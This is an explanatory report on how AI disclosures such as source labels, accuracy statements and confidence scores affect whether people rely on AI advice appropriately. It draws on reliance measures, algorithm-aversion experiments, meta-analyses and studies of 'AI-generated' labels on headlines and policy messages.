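# Designing AI disclosures that calibrate trust rather than uniformly lowering it

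## What it means for trust in AI to be calibrated, and how experiments measure it

An AI disclosure is any statement to people about the use, performance, certainty or origin of an AI system or its output. Examples include the words "AI-generated" under a picture, a notice that a diagnostic program is right nine times in ten, and a confidence percentage beside a single answer. Disclosures serve several purposes, including honesty about authorship. They can also help people follow an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

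A disclosure calibrates trust when it leads people to trust an AI as much as its reliability warrants, both on average and from one answer to the next. Someone with calibrated trust in a program with an 80% success rate expects about four good answers in five, and trusts the bad answer less than the four good ones. A person can know the average exactly without knowing which answer is bad. A disclosure can fail outright by leading people to discount everything the AI produces or to trust all of it more.

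### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the extent to which a person expects the AI to be right or to serve them well, whereas reliance is behaviour, the extent to which they act on its advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available. Another customer may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation as a mistake. Trust usually raises reliance, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, treat it as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

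Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Both are behaviors, so researchers cannot observe them with a questionnaire.

Questionnaires are cheap to run, and many studies of disclosure only ask people how much they trust the system. The answers predict those people's behavior poorly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares participants' scores on a trust questionnaire with how often they followed the AI's recommendations. It reports a correlation of 0.425, which means the scores account for about 18% of the variation in following the advice. Even a perfect correlation would show only how often people follow the AI, not whether they follow it when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that users can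 express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. So if a label lowers the average trust rating by half a point, we still don't know whether people's decisions got better or worse.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Most researchers observe reliance using the judge-adviser system, a design borrowed from the study of human advice. The participant is the judge and the AI is the adviser. The participant gives a first answer on a case, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final one. In one study, participants watched a video and marked on a slider how sure they were that it was a deepfake. They then saw an AI model's estimate and could move the slider.

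The first answer matters because people often agree with an AI without following it. If a doctor and a program both call a mole harmless, we can't tell from the doctor's final verdict whether the doctor relied on the program. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude every case in which the two agree at the start, which leaves four outcomes. Under-reliance is keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, and over-reliance is switching from a right answer to wrong advice. In the other two outcomes, the person switches from a wrong answer to right advice or keeps a right answer despite wrong advice.

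Schoeffer and colleagues object to the sequential design because in many real decisions people do not give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. They prefer to study the concurrent design, which shows the advice from the start. This design is closer to ordinary use, but researchers cannot tell from it whether people followed the advice or would have given the same answer without it. The sequential design is much more common. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it and 4 used the concurrent design (some used both).

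These experiments use several measures, and only some of them depend on whether answers are correct. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switches to the AI's answer. Neither depends on who was right, so a rise in either could be good or bad.

For numerical answers, such as the price of a used car, researchers use the weight on advice:

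weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a participant first values a car at £10,000, the AI advises £14,000, and the participant settles on £11,000, they have moved £1,000 of a possible £4,000, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted it fully. This measure is more detailed than a count of switches but, like that count, it leaves out the car's true price, so it can't show whether a participant relied too little on an accurate AI or too much on an inaccurate one.

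The remedy is to compute acceptance separately for right and wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, among those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review report the first measure and nine report the second. Some also report accuracy with initial disagreement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AI systems at once, defines this as the proportion of correct final answers among cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

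*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest set of such figures. It pools ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong, so they could tell right advice from wrong to some extent. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person in about 34, and was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. At those adoption rates, people ended up right in 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements, but they would have been right in 21 if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

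### Why less trust is not better trust

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Take a task with two options, such as genuine or fake. The AI's advice is right with probability p. The user accepts right advice at rate a and wrong advice at rate b. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice lands the user on the right answer, and rejecting right advice lands the user on the wrong one. The user therefore ends up right in two situations: the advice was right and the user accepted it, which happens with probability p·a, or the advice was wrong and the user rejected it, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − b). Adding them gives

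accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Here is the formula at work on 100 answers, with a good adviser and a bad one.

| The user's habit | Right answers when p = 0.8 | Right answers when p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of all advice | 72 + 2 = 74 | 36 + 6 = 42 |
| Accepts 70% of all advice | 56 + 6 = 62 | 28 + 18 = 46 |
| Accepts 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice | 72 + 10 = 82 | 36 + 30 = 66 |

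Lowering acceptance from 90% to 70% for right and wrong advice alike is a uniform shift. It loses 12 correct answers with the good adviser and gains 4 with the bad one. Discrimination means accepting right advice more often than wrong advice, and it scores highest with either adviser. With the good adviser, it is also the only habit in the table that beats accepting all advice, which would score 80.

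If a user accepts correct and incorrect advice at the same rate r, the formula simplifies to (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·r. Accuracy rises with r when p is above one half, falls when p is below it, and stays the same when p equals one half.

Real users who reject advice do not pick the other option blindly; they have opinions of their own. Berger and colleagues write out the accuracy of a person who answers first and reconsiders only on disagreement. Suppose the person's own answers are right with probability h, independently of the AI's. If the person adopts right and wrong advice at the same rate r, their expression reduces to

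accuracy = h + r·(p − h)

which slides from the person's own accuracy at r = 0 to the AI's at r = 1. A uniform cut in acceptance therefore helps only when the advice is worse than the user's own alternative. Schemmer and colleagues reach the same rule by another road: if nobody can detect the errors, follow the AI always when it is better on average and never when it is worse.

The ten datasets contain cases of both kinds. When the task was to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. They would have done much better simply by taking the AI's advice more often, and a disclosure that made everyone warier would have seriously hurt their accuracy. When the task was to judge whether book reviews were positive or negative, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, so the gains had to come from telling when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

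Raw counts of mistakes can hide this. The user who accepts 90% of advice from the good adviser gets 74 answers right. Of the 26 mistakes, 18 come from accepting wrong advice and only 8 from rejecting right advice. Accepting everything would have raised the score to 80, but a designer who sees these counts might well diagnose over-reliance and add a sterner warning. If the warning lowers acceptance of all advice, the score drops towards 62. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in the research literature: people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, yet most of their lost points come from accepting its errors.

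They separate how much people rely on the AI from when they rely on it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly, and split the shortfall in two. Reliance loss is the part caused by following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss is the part caused by following it on the wrong occasions, given that overall level. The table includes an example of discrimination loss. The discriminating user with the good adviser accepts 82 pieces of advice (72 right and 10 wrong) and scores 82, while a user who relied on the adviser just as much, but accepted 82% of everything without discrimination, would score about 69.

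Berger and colleagues draw a similar distinction using signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying how people tell a signal from noise. They measure discrimination as d′ = z(a) − z(b) and the general leaning for or against advice as c = −½[z(a) + z(b)], where z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A negative c means the user tends to accept advice. For the user who accepts 90% of everything, d′ is 0 and c is about −1.28. If that user's acceptance rate falls to 70% for all advice, c rises to about −0.52 but d′ stays at 0. The discriminating user has a d′ of about 1.28.

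Studies define excessive reliance differently. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests. The first is whether people accept more advice than the system gets right. The second is whether they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The third and strictest is whether wrong advice draws people away from right answers more often than right advice corrects their wrong ones. The first test is a bad one because it classes the discriminating user, who accepts advice 82 times from an adviser that is right 80 times, as relying too much, but not the user who accepts 70% of all advice, right or wrong, and scores 62.

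### What a disclosure can add

To discriminate between right and wrong answers, users need information that differs between the two. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone who gets the same kind of output every time has no basis for following it on one occasion and overriding it on the next. The same holds for a label. If "AI-generated" appears on all 100 answers, each labelled answer has the same chance p of being right, so the label can change how much people accept on average but can't show them which 20 answers are wrong.

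A constant label might improve calibration indirectly by prompting people to look harder at each answer, which could help them catch errors. The information would then come from the user's own knowledge and effort, so the label would help only those who have some means of checking.

A signal that varies is not enough to calibrate trust either, as an experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's assessment from each source. When the two assessments agreed, participants who could see this followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. They took agreement as a sign that the advice was correct, without any evidence that it was. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change how much participants followed the advice.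 By design, the AI was right in 75% of cases whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement could not have helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

The information in a disclosure can concern four things:

- source: whether the advice or content comes from an AI, a person or both;
- general performance: how often the system is right;
- certainty about this answer: a confidence score, for instance, or a phrase such as "I'm not sure";
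- origin: how people and tools made the content, who checked it, and what material it draws on.

These disclosures affect different parts of the formula. A statement of source is usually the same on every answer, and its effect depends on what people already believe about AI. Some people prefer human judgement to an algorithm that does as well or better (algorithm aversion), and others give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm (algorithm appreciation). Neither habit depends on whether the answer at hand is right. A success rate gives people an estimate of p, which they can compare with their own ability. Guo and colleagues separate this from the problem of judging a particular case. Publishing the system's accuracy on fresh test data may correct a mistaken belief about how good it is in general but still leave people unable or unwilling to weigh the answer in front of them.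 A statement of certainty about that answer can separate a from b directly if the scores are calibrated well enough that low certainty falls mostly on wrong answers. Details of origin can also separate a from b when they vary with quality or give the reader something to check.

### The error rates that researchers choose

In many experiments, the researcher sets p instead of measuring it on a real AI system. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) describes a simulated AI that gave each participant the best suggestion in five trials, a middling one in two and the worst in one, for an average score of 75%. The AI in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) was right every time it intervened, so participants could not over-rely on it. Researchers who want to measure a and b equally well have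 a good reason to plant errors in about half of the answers, since rare errors yield few observations of how people treat them. Users who ask a good system easy questions may see far fewer errors than that.

This matters because most disclosures that reduce acceptance of wrong advice also reduce acceptance of right advice at least a little. Whether the trade pays depends on p. A disclosure that lowers b by one amount and a by another improves accuracy only if

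(fall in b) ÷ (fall in a) > p ÷ (1 − p)

With errors in half of the answers, the fall in b need only be the larger of the two. At p = 0.8 it must be more than four times as large, and at p = 0.95 more than nineteen times. Take an invented warning that brings acceptance of right advice from 95% down to 85% and acceptance of wrong advice from 80% down to 50%. That is a respectable gain in discrimination. In an experiment with errors in half of the answers it lifts accuracy from 57.5% to 67.5%. Put the same warning on a system that is right 95% of the time and, if people respond as they did in the laboratory, accuracy falls from about 91% to 83%. (The sums count every mistake as equally costly. Where following a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a right one, the warning may still be worth it.)

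They may not respond as they did in the laboratory. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people soon over-relied on highly reliable automation and under-relied on unreliable automation. Someone who has just seen several errors in a row reads a warning differently from someone who has seen none in a month. So it is not safe to carry a and b over from an experiment and change only p, although a study that reports both rates, rather than only average accuracy, at least allows a rough correction.

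How often people encounter AI errors is hard to estimate because it depends on the system and the question, but it is easier to survey how often they think AI makes mistakes. In the survey behind *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 2% of respondents said that generative AI never makes mistakes, 18% said rarely, and 70% said sometimes or more often. These answers are impressions, and "sometimes" could mean anything from one answer in a hundred to one in three.

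Laboratory participants also have less at stake. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, looked at 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI help. Of the 88 that described their payments, 41 mentioned only a base payment, so their participants may have earned the same for careful answers as for careless ones.

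But experiments may also overstate how careful people are, because they make participants stop and decide on each answer, while people outside the laboratory can just carry on. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that contained something checkable. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of the replies and proceeded in the rest, though some of those who proceeded may have checked elsewhere. The transcripts do not record which answers were right, so they cannot be used to calculate the two acceptance rates that the experiments provide.

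## When people reject algorithms and when they prefer them

The effect of a label that says only "AI" depends on what readers already believe about AI, and experiments on those beliefs have produced conflicting results. In some, people abandon an algorithm that forecasts better than they do, while in others they give a number more weight because they think an algorithm produced it. What participants had seen before deciding explains most of the disagreement.

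### After people have seen an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of five experiments, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each real applicant, including test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted the applicant's later performance as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcome from the same facts.

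The researchers split participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants next to the true results. Another made its own predictions and then saw the results. A third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then made one choice for all ten remaining applicants, which was whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the true result.

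Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own predictions. But participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, chose it far less often than those who had not. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own had the best evidence that the model was better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Judging from the test statistics, they chose it roughly 40 percentage points less often than people who had never seen the model perform.

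In two more experiments, with 410 and 1,036 online participants, the task was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's lead was much bigger here, with people's own errors nearly twice as large as the model's. Participants bet on one forecast, which paid $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Seeing the model err still made people less likely to choose it, but the same calculation gives a gap of only about 13 points in the smaller experiment and 15 in the larger. In the larger one, even among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to get a rank exactly right, 63% chose it if they had not seen it at work and 55% if they had. Attachment to one's own judgement doesn't fully explain the drop either, because it was still about 23 points when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

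In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. Those who had watched the model expected it to get about 15, so watching it made their beliefs more accurate but their choices worse. To choose well, they needed to compare the model accurately with themselves, but they did not weigh both sides' errors equally. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human err lowered confidence in the human in only one. When people had equal confidence in the two, most bet on the human.

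Participants' ratings suggest one reason. They thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. On that view, a model that errs will repeat the error, whereas a person may do better next time.

Not every experiment finds the effect. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023) tracked 87 people through a series of forecasts and did not find aversion immediately after bad advice from an otherwise good algorithm. If anything, participants seemed to give the algorithm more weight over time. A study this small hardly overturns five larger experiments, but a series of forecasts is closer to everyday use of a tool than a single irrevocable bet is.

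### Before anyone has seen an error

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested the effect of the source label alone. They used the judge-adviser design and measured how much weight participants gave the advice. The advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the same number to other people or to an algorithm, since averaging is a simple algorithm.

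| Task | Participants | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast the chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how attractive and funny one stranger would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the weight again, with advice from "another participant" as the human version | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

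The matchmaking result is the most surprising because it concerns personal taste. The researchers described that experiment to 119 academics, recruited largely through a society for the study of judgement and decision-making, and asked them to predict the outcome. The academics expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave it 0.12 less.

People can prefer algorithmic advice and still rely on it too little. In a follow-up with 671 people, some learned that the advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm that had averaged all 314 guesses. The best policy is to move one's own estimate about halfway towards a single stranger's guess and all the way to the average. Participants moved 0.24 of the way to the stranger's guess and 0.34 of the way to the average, so they gave the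 algorithm more weight but fell further short of the best policy.

In more recent work, people also followed language models' advice only partially. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed them an AI's recommendation. After seeing it, 81% changed their allocation, typically making about half of the suggested adjustment. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether the AI label made people more or less willing to follow the advice.

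Experts were the exception in the experiments of Logg and colleagues. The researchers put four questions to 301 online participants and 70 professionals in US national security: the photograph question again, a forecast of Tesla's sales, and two forecasts about world politics. The lay participants gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals discounted advice in general, whether the label was human or algorithm, so the algorithm label could do little to raise their reliance. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice carried a human label, but the lay participants did better when it carried the algorithm label. The sample is small, and the professionals were also older and almost all men, so expertise may not be the only cause.

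### Why the two results can both be true

The 2015 experiments on aversion compared people who had watched a model err with people who had not, while the experiments on appreciation tested how a label affected people who had seen no errors. Their findings overlap, because the 2015 groups that had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent.

Logg and colleagues checked this with the airline task from 2015, but gave participants no information about performance. The 403 participants chose whose estimate would decide their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. People who prefer their own judgement to an algorithm's may therefore be showing ordinary overconfidence, which would also lead them to prefer it to a human adviser's.

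Telling people that an algorithm makes errors may be enough to lower its use, even if they never see it make one. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) used the airline task again but told participants that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average. Only 47% chose it over their own forecasts. The comparison with the 66% is loose, because pay and the number of forecasts differed, but it suggests that disclosing the error deters some people who would have been better off using the model.

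In ordinary life, people see the AI label before they see the model's errors. Someone who expects 30 exact answers out of 50 because they come from a model is likely to be disappointed when it gets 6, even if no human could get more than 2.

### What the pooled studies show

Researchers have since compared people's responses to AI and to humans in hundreds of settings, and two teams pooled the results in 2025. Both used Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual responses vary). Here a negative d means people responded less favourably to AI than to humans. At d = −0.50, the average response to the AI would fall at about the 31st percentile of responses to the human.

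Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people consider whether AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether the task calls for treating someone as an individual. Where AI seems more capable and personal treatment seems unnecessary, they found appreciation (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other settings they found aversion (d = −0.50, −0.63 to −0.37). Both conditions have to hold, as co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. People will still resist an AI they consider brilliant if they want someone to consider their particular case.

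A summary by MIT Sloan gives two examples of appreciation: predicting a product's sales and working out the period of a painting. It also explains that the team classified the studies by having coders rate how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task needed personal treatment. One weakness is that these ratings came from the coders rather than the participants. This also means that the two conditions describe where appreciation tends to occur but don't prove that changing either one would produce it. The matchmaking experiment is hard to fit into this pattern, because participants preferred the algorithm even though predicting what a particular person will find attractive seems like a very personal task. Perhaps this was because they were judging on someone else's behalf and did not want personal treatment for themselves.

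Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found mild resistance to AI on average (d = −0.21). The average is a poor guide to any particular case because, according to their published statistical output, a similar new study could be expected to find anything from −1.20 (very strong aversion) to 0.78 (strong appreciation).

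Part of that spread comes from whether researchers compared the AI with human experts or non-experts. The AI did worse than experts (d = −0.27) but no differently from non-experts (d = 0.01). About four in five of the effects came from comparisons with experts, so the average mostly reflects those.

Not all of this resistance is algorithm aversion. When a study presented the AI as inferior to the human, d was −0.53, but preferring the human in that case is reasonable. The effect was −0.23 when the two were presented as equal and −0.11 when the AI was presented as superior, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These figures cover fewer than half of the effects, because the rest could not be classified by performance. They suggest that people take performance into account when told about it, but do not clearly prefer the AI even when it is better.

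Resistance has also weakened over time. The effect was −0.42 in studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those published from 2020 on. In the later period, people's beliefs about AI were no less favourable than their beliefs about humans (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) were still less favourable to AI. The newest studies in the pool date from 2023, so few participants can have had much experience with chatbots, and even the later figures may be out of date.

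Both teams found that results depend on whether each person judges one source or two. Resistance was stronger when the same people judged both an AI and a human (−0.38) than when each person judged only one (−0.19), and Qin and colleagues likewise found more appreciation in studies where each person saw one source. A feed that labels only some posts encourages the same side-by-side comparison. This comparison does not always favour the human. When Logg and colleagues let 52 people choose an adviser for the photograph task, 75% picked the algorithm.

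The teams' findings on robots conflict. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots scored worst of any type of AI, at −0.83. That score rests on only 13 effects, so basing a labelling policy on it would be unwise.

### Cadets, civilians and a statement about testing

Most of these studies measure preferences or average reliance without accounting for whether the advice was right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) randomly varied whether it was right. They compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then heard a recommendation from an AI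 or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers also randomly described the source as extensively tested or still in testing.

Labeling the adviser "AI" or "human" made little difference. Cadets switched answers in 6.5% of rounds after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human, and the public in 12.1% and 11.1%. Cadets did respond to the statement about testing, switching in 8.5% of rounds when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The public hardly reacted to it. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of better calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory a well-tested system should be right more often. But in the experiment, right and wrong advice came at random under both descriptions, so the source described as well tested was no more likely to be right, and the statement could only change the cadets' overall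 willingness to switch.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public did so in 9.0%. The cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. On these figures, under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance in both groups, and whatever made the cadets better at resisting wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept right advice.

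However, the figures for rejecting correct advice are probably much too high. The researchers say they counted cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest they also counted cases in which it agreed. Cadets completed 2,360 rounds, half of them easy, and an AI gave the advice in 44%. That makes about 520 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. Since there were two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random, the AI must have agreed with the first answer in about half of these rounds. Many of the "rejections" therefore look like cadets who started with the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it. Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding every case of initial agreement.

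The figures for following wrong advice don't have this problem, because someone who switches to a wrong answer must have started with the right one. After adjusting for skill and background, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8% of rounds with wrong advice, compared with 18% for the public. The reason for the difference is less certain. The cadets had training in AI and in military decisions, but they also took part three years after the public and were much better at the task in practice rounds (77% correct against 52%). The adjustment for skill may not remove all of that advantage.

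### Ways to reduce aversion

The 2018 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would use an algorithm more if they could adjust its forecasts, without being given more information about it. Participants predicted 20 school pupils' percentiles on a mathematics test. The researchers told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the forecasts, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later experiment on the same task, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. The model was chosen by 71% of participants who could adjust its forecasts by 10 percentiles, 68% of those who could adjust them by only 2, and 47% of those who could not adjust them at all.

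People who could make small adjustments to a model's forecasts made better forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model, not because their adjustments improved it. On the airline task, people who could overrule ten of the model's twenty forecasts were as keen to use it as people who could make small adjustments, but did no better than people without either option, partly because some of them made large changes. In Guo and colleagues' terms, slight control reduces the loss from relying too little on the model overall, but does not help people identify which forecasts are wrong. A replication, *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, only partly confirmed the benefit, so its size is somewhat uncertain.

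Some remedies are disclosures. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments, with 1,167 people and real incentives, in which people used an algorithm more when a "learning" label told them that its predictions improved over time. That fits the belief participants expressed in 2015 that people learn from mistakes and models do not.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found a modest overall reduction (0.23). Changes to the setting where people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect (0.55). The most promising changes included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Designers should interpret these results with caution, because success here means that people used the algorithm more. A count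 of satisfied users, like any label that is the same for every answer, cannot show people which answers are wrong.

### What this predicts for labels

The effect of an "AI-generated" label probably depends on who readers would otherwise have assumed wrote the text. If they would have assumed an expert wrote it, such as a doctor or a reporter, the label is likely to lower their reliance on the text. If they would have assumed an anonymous stranger wrote it, the label may have no effect or even raise their reliance. Readers will probably accept the label more readily on a sales forecast than on advice about their own illness or career, where people want someone to consider their case.

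A source label will have little effect on an expert who ignores most advice, although the results from the cadets suggest that people with relevant training may respond to being told how well a system has been tested. If a reader thinks AI is nearly infallible, the label may increase reliance at first but make the first visible mistake more damaging.

These differences can cancel out. If a label raises the weight that half of its readers give to advice by 0.1 and lowers it by 0.1 for the other half, a trial that reports only the average will find no effect, even though every reader's reliance has changed. To detect this, researchers would have to ask participants what they expect of AI before showing them the label, and report results separately for those with high and low expectations.

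## The label "AI-generated" on headlines, posts and political messages

Social media companies attach labels such as "AI-generated" or "AI info" to posts, and several governments now require such labels. To calibrate trust, the labels would have to lower belief in false content more than belief in true content. Many experiments can't test this because they use only accurate or only misleading material, so the few that use both deserve the most attention.

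### Headlines, true and false

One of those few is *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024). In the first experiment, about 2,000 Americans saw 16 news headlines styled as Facebook posts, half true and half false. Each story had two versions, the original headline and one that ChatGPT wrote from the article, so the researchers could vary truth, authorship and label separately. Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them.

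Labelling the AI-written headlines lowered their rated accuracy by 0.21 points, a small drop that was about the same for true and false headlines. Human-written headlines lost a similar amount when the researchers wrongly labelled them as AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, and the label left that gap roughly unchanged. Participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the label roughly cancelled that advantage.

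Altay and Gilardi also tested the label "False" on the false headlines. It lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much as the AI label. Since only false headlines carried it, the whole reduction widened the gap between ratings of true and false headlines. But someone has to check the facts before applying this label, which is much more work than finding out whether a writer used ChatGPT.

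The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, investigated the cause of the drop. Some participants saw the label without explanation, and others first read one of three definitions of it. In the weakest, a journalist wrote the article and AI polished the text. In the middle one, AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources. In the strongest, AI chose the topic and wrote everything. The unexplained label lowered ratings by 0.10 points and the strongest definition by 0.08, while the two weaker definitions had no detectable effect. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers take an unexplained label to mean full automation, with no human supervision.

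When asked directly, participants agreed that "AI-generated" means AI wrote the whole article (5.11 on a 7-point scale), but they tended to disagree that it means AI chose the topic (3.29). They seem to picture a machine writing the text, perhaps on a topic a person chose. However readers interpret the label, an explanation that removes its penalty from true and false headlines alike does not help them tell the two apart.

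### Why a message can seem less accurate and still persuade

The label's effect on belief does not necessarily carry over to opinions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a one-sentence note that ChatGPT had generated it. The participants came from a random sample of the population, whereas most studies of labels use volunteers from online panels.

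The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a 5-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in online news. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in newsrooms. Calculated from the published coefficients, the drop was about 0.08 points for them and 0.24 for the others. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the drop may well be smaller today.

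The experiment compared a one-sided version of its article, which promoted the policy, with a balanced version that gave both benefits and costs. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of both by about the same amount, although a careful reader might trust the one-sided version less. Because the experiment used only one article, it could not compare true content with false.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion by asking 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI-generated message in favour of it. Each participant considered one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were not told who wrote the message, while others were told that it was by "an expert AI model" or a human policy expert.

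Of the participants who saw a statement of authorship, 92% believed it. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label changed this by only an estimated 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share did not change detectably either. However, messages labeled as AI-generated persuaded older participants about 3 points less than messages labeled as human-written.

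One reason perceived accuracy can fall without persuasion falling is that people who can't check a claim have little to judge it by except its source, but they can weigh an argument for themselves. The argument that colleges should pay their athletes because they earn money from them is equally good whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that their messages may have been unusually resistant to labels because they relied on evidence and logic. Wang and colleagues suggest another reason, that support for a policy reflects settled political views. That could explain their own result but not the American one, because Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which few people had firm opinions, and the messages did change minds.

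The effect may also be too small for the experiment to detect. If the label reduced the messages' influence by a tenth, support would be about one point lower, which is well inside the confidence interval. The experiment rules out only a loss of more than about a fifth. Calling the model an "expert" may also have offset some of the distrust that a plain label causes.

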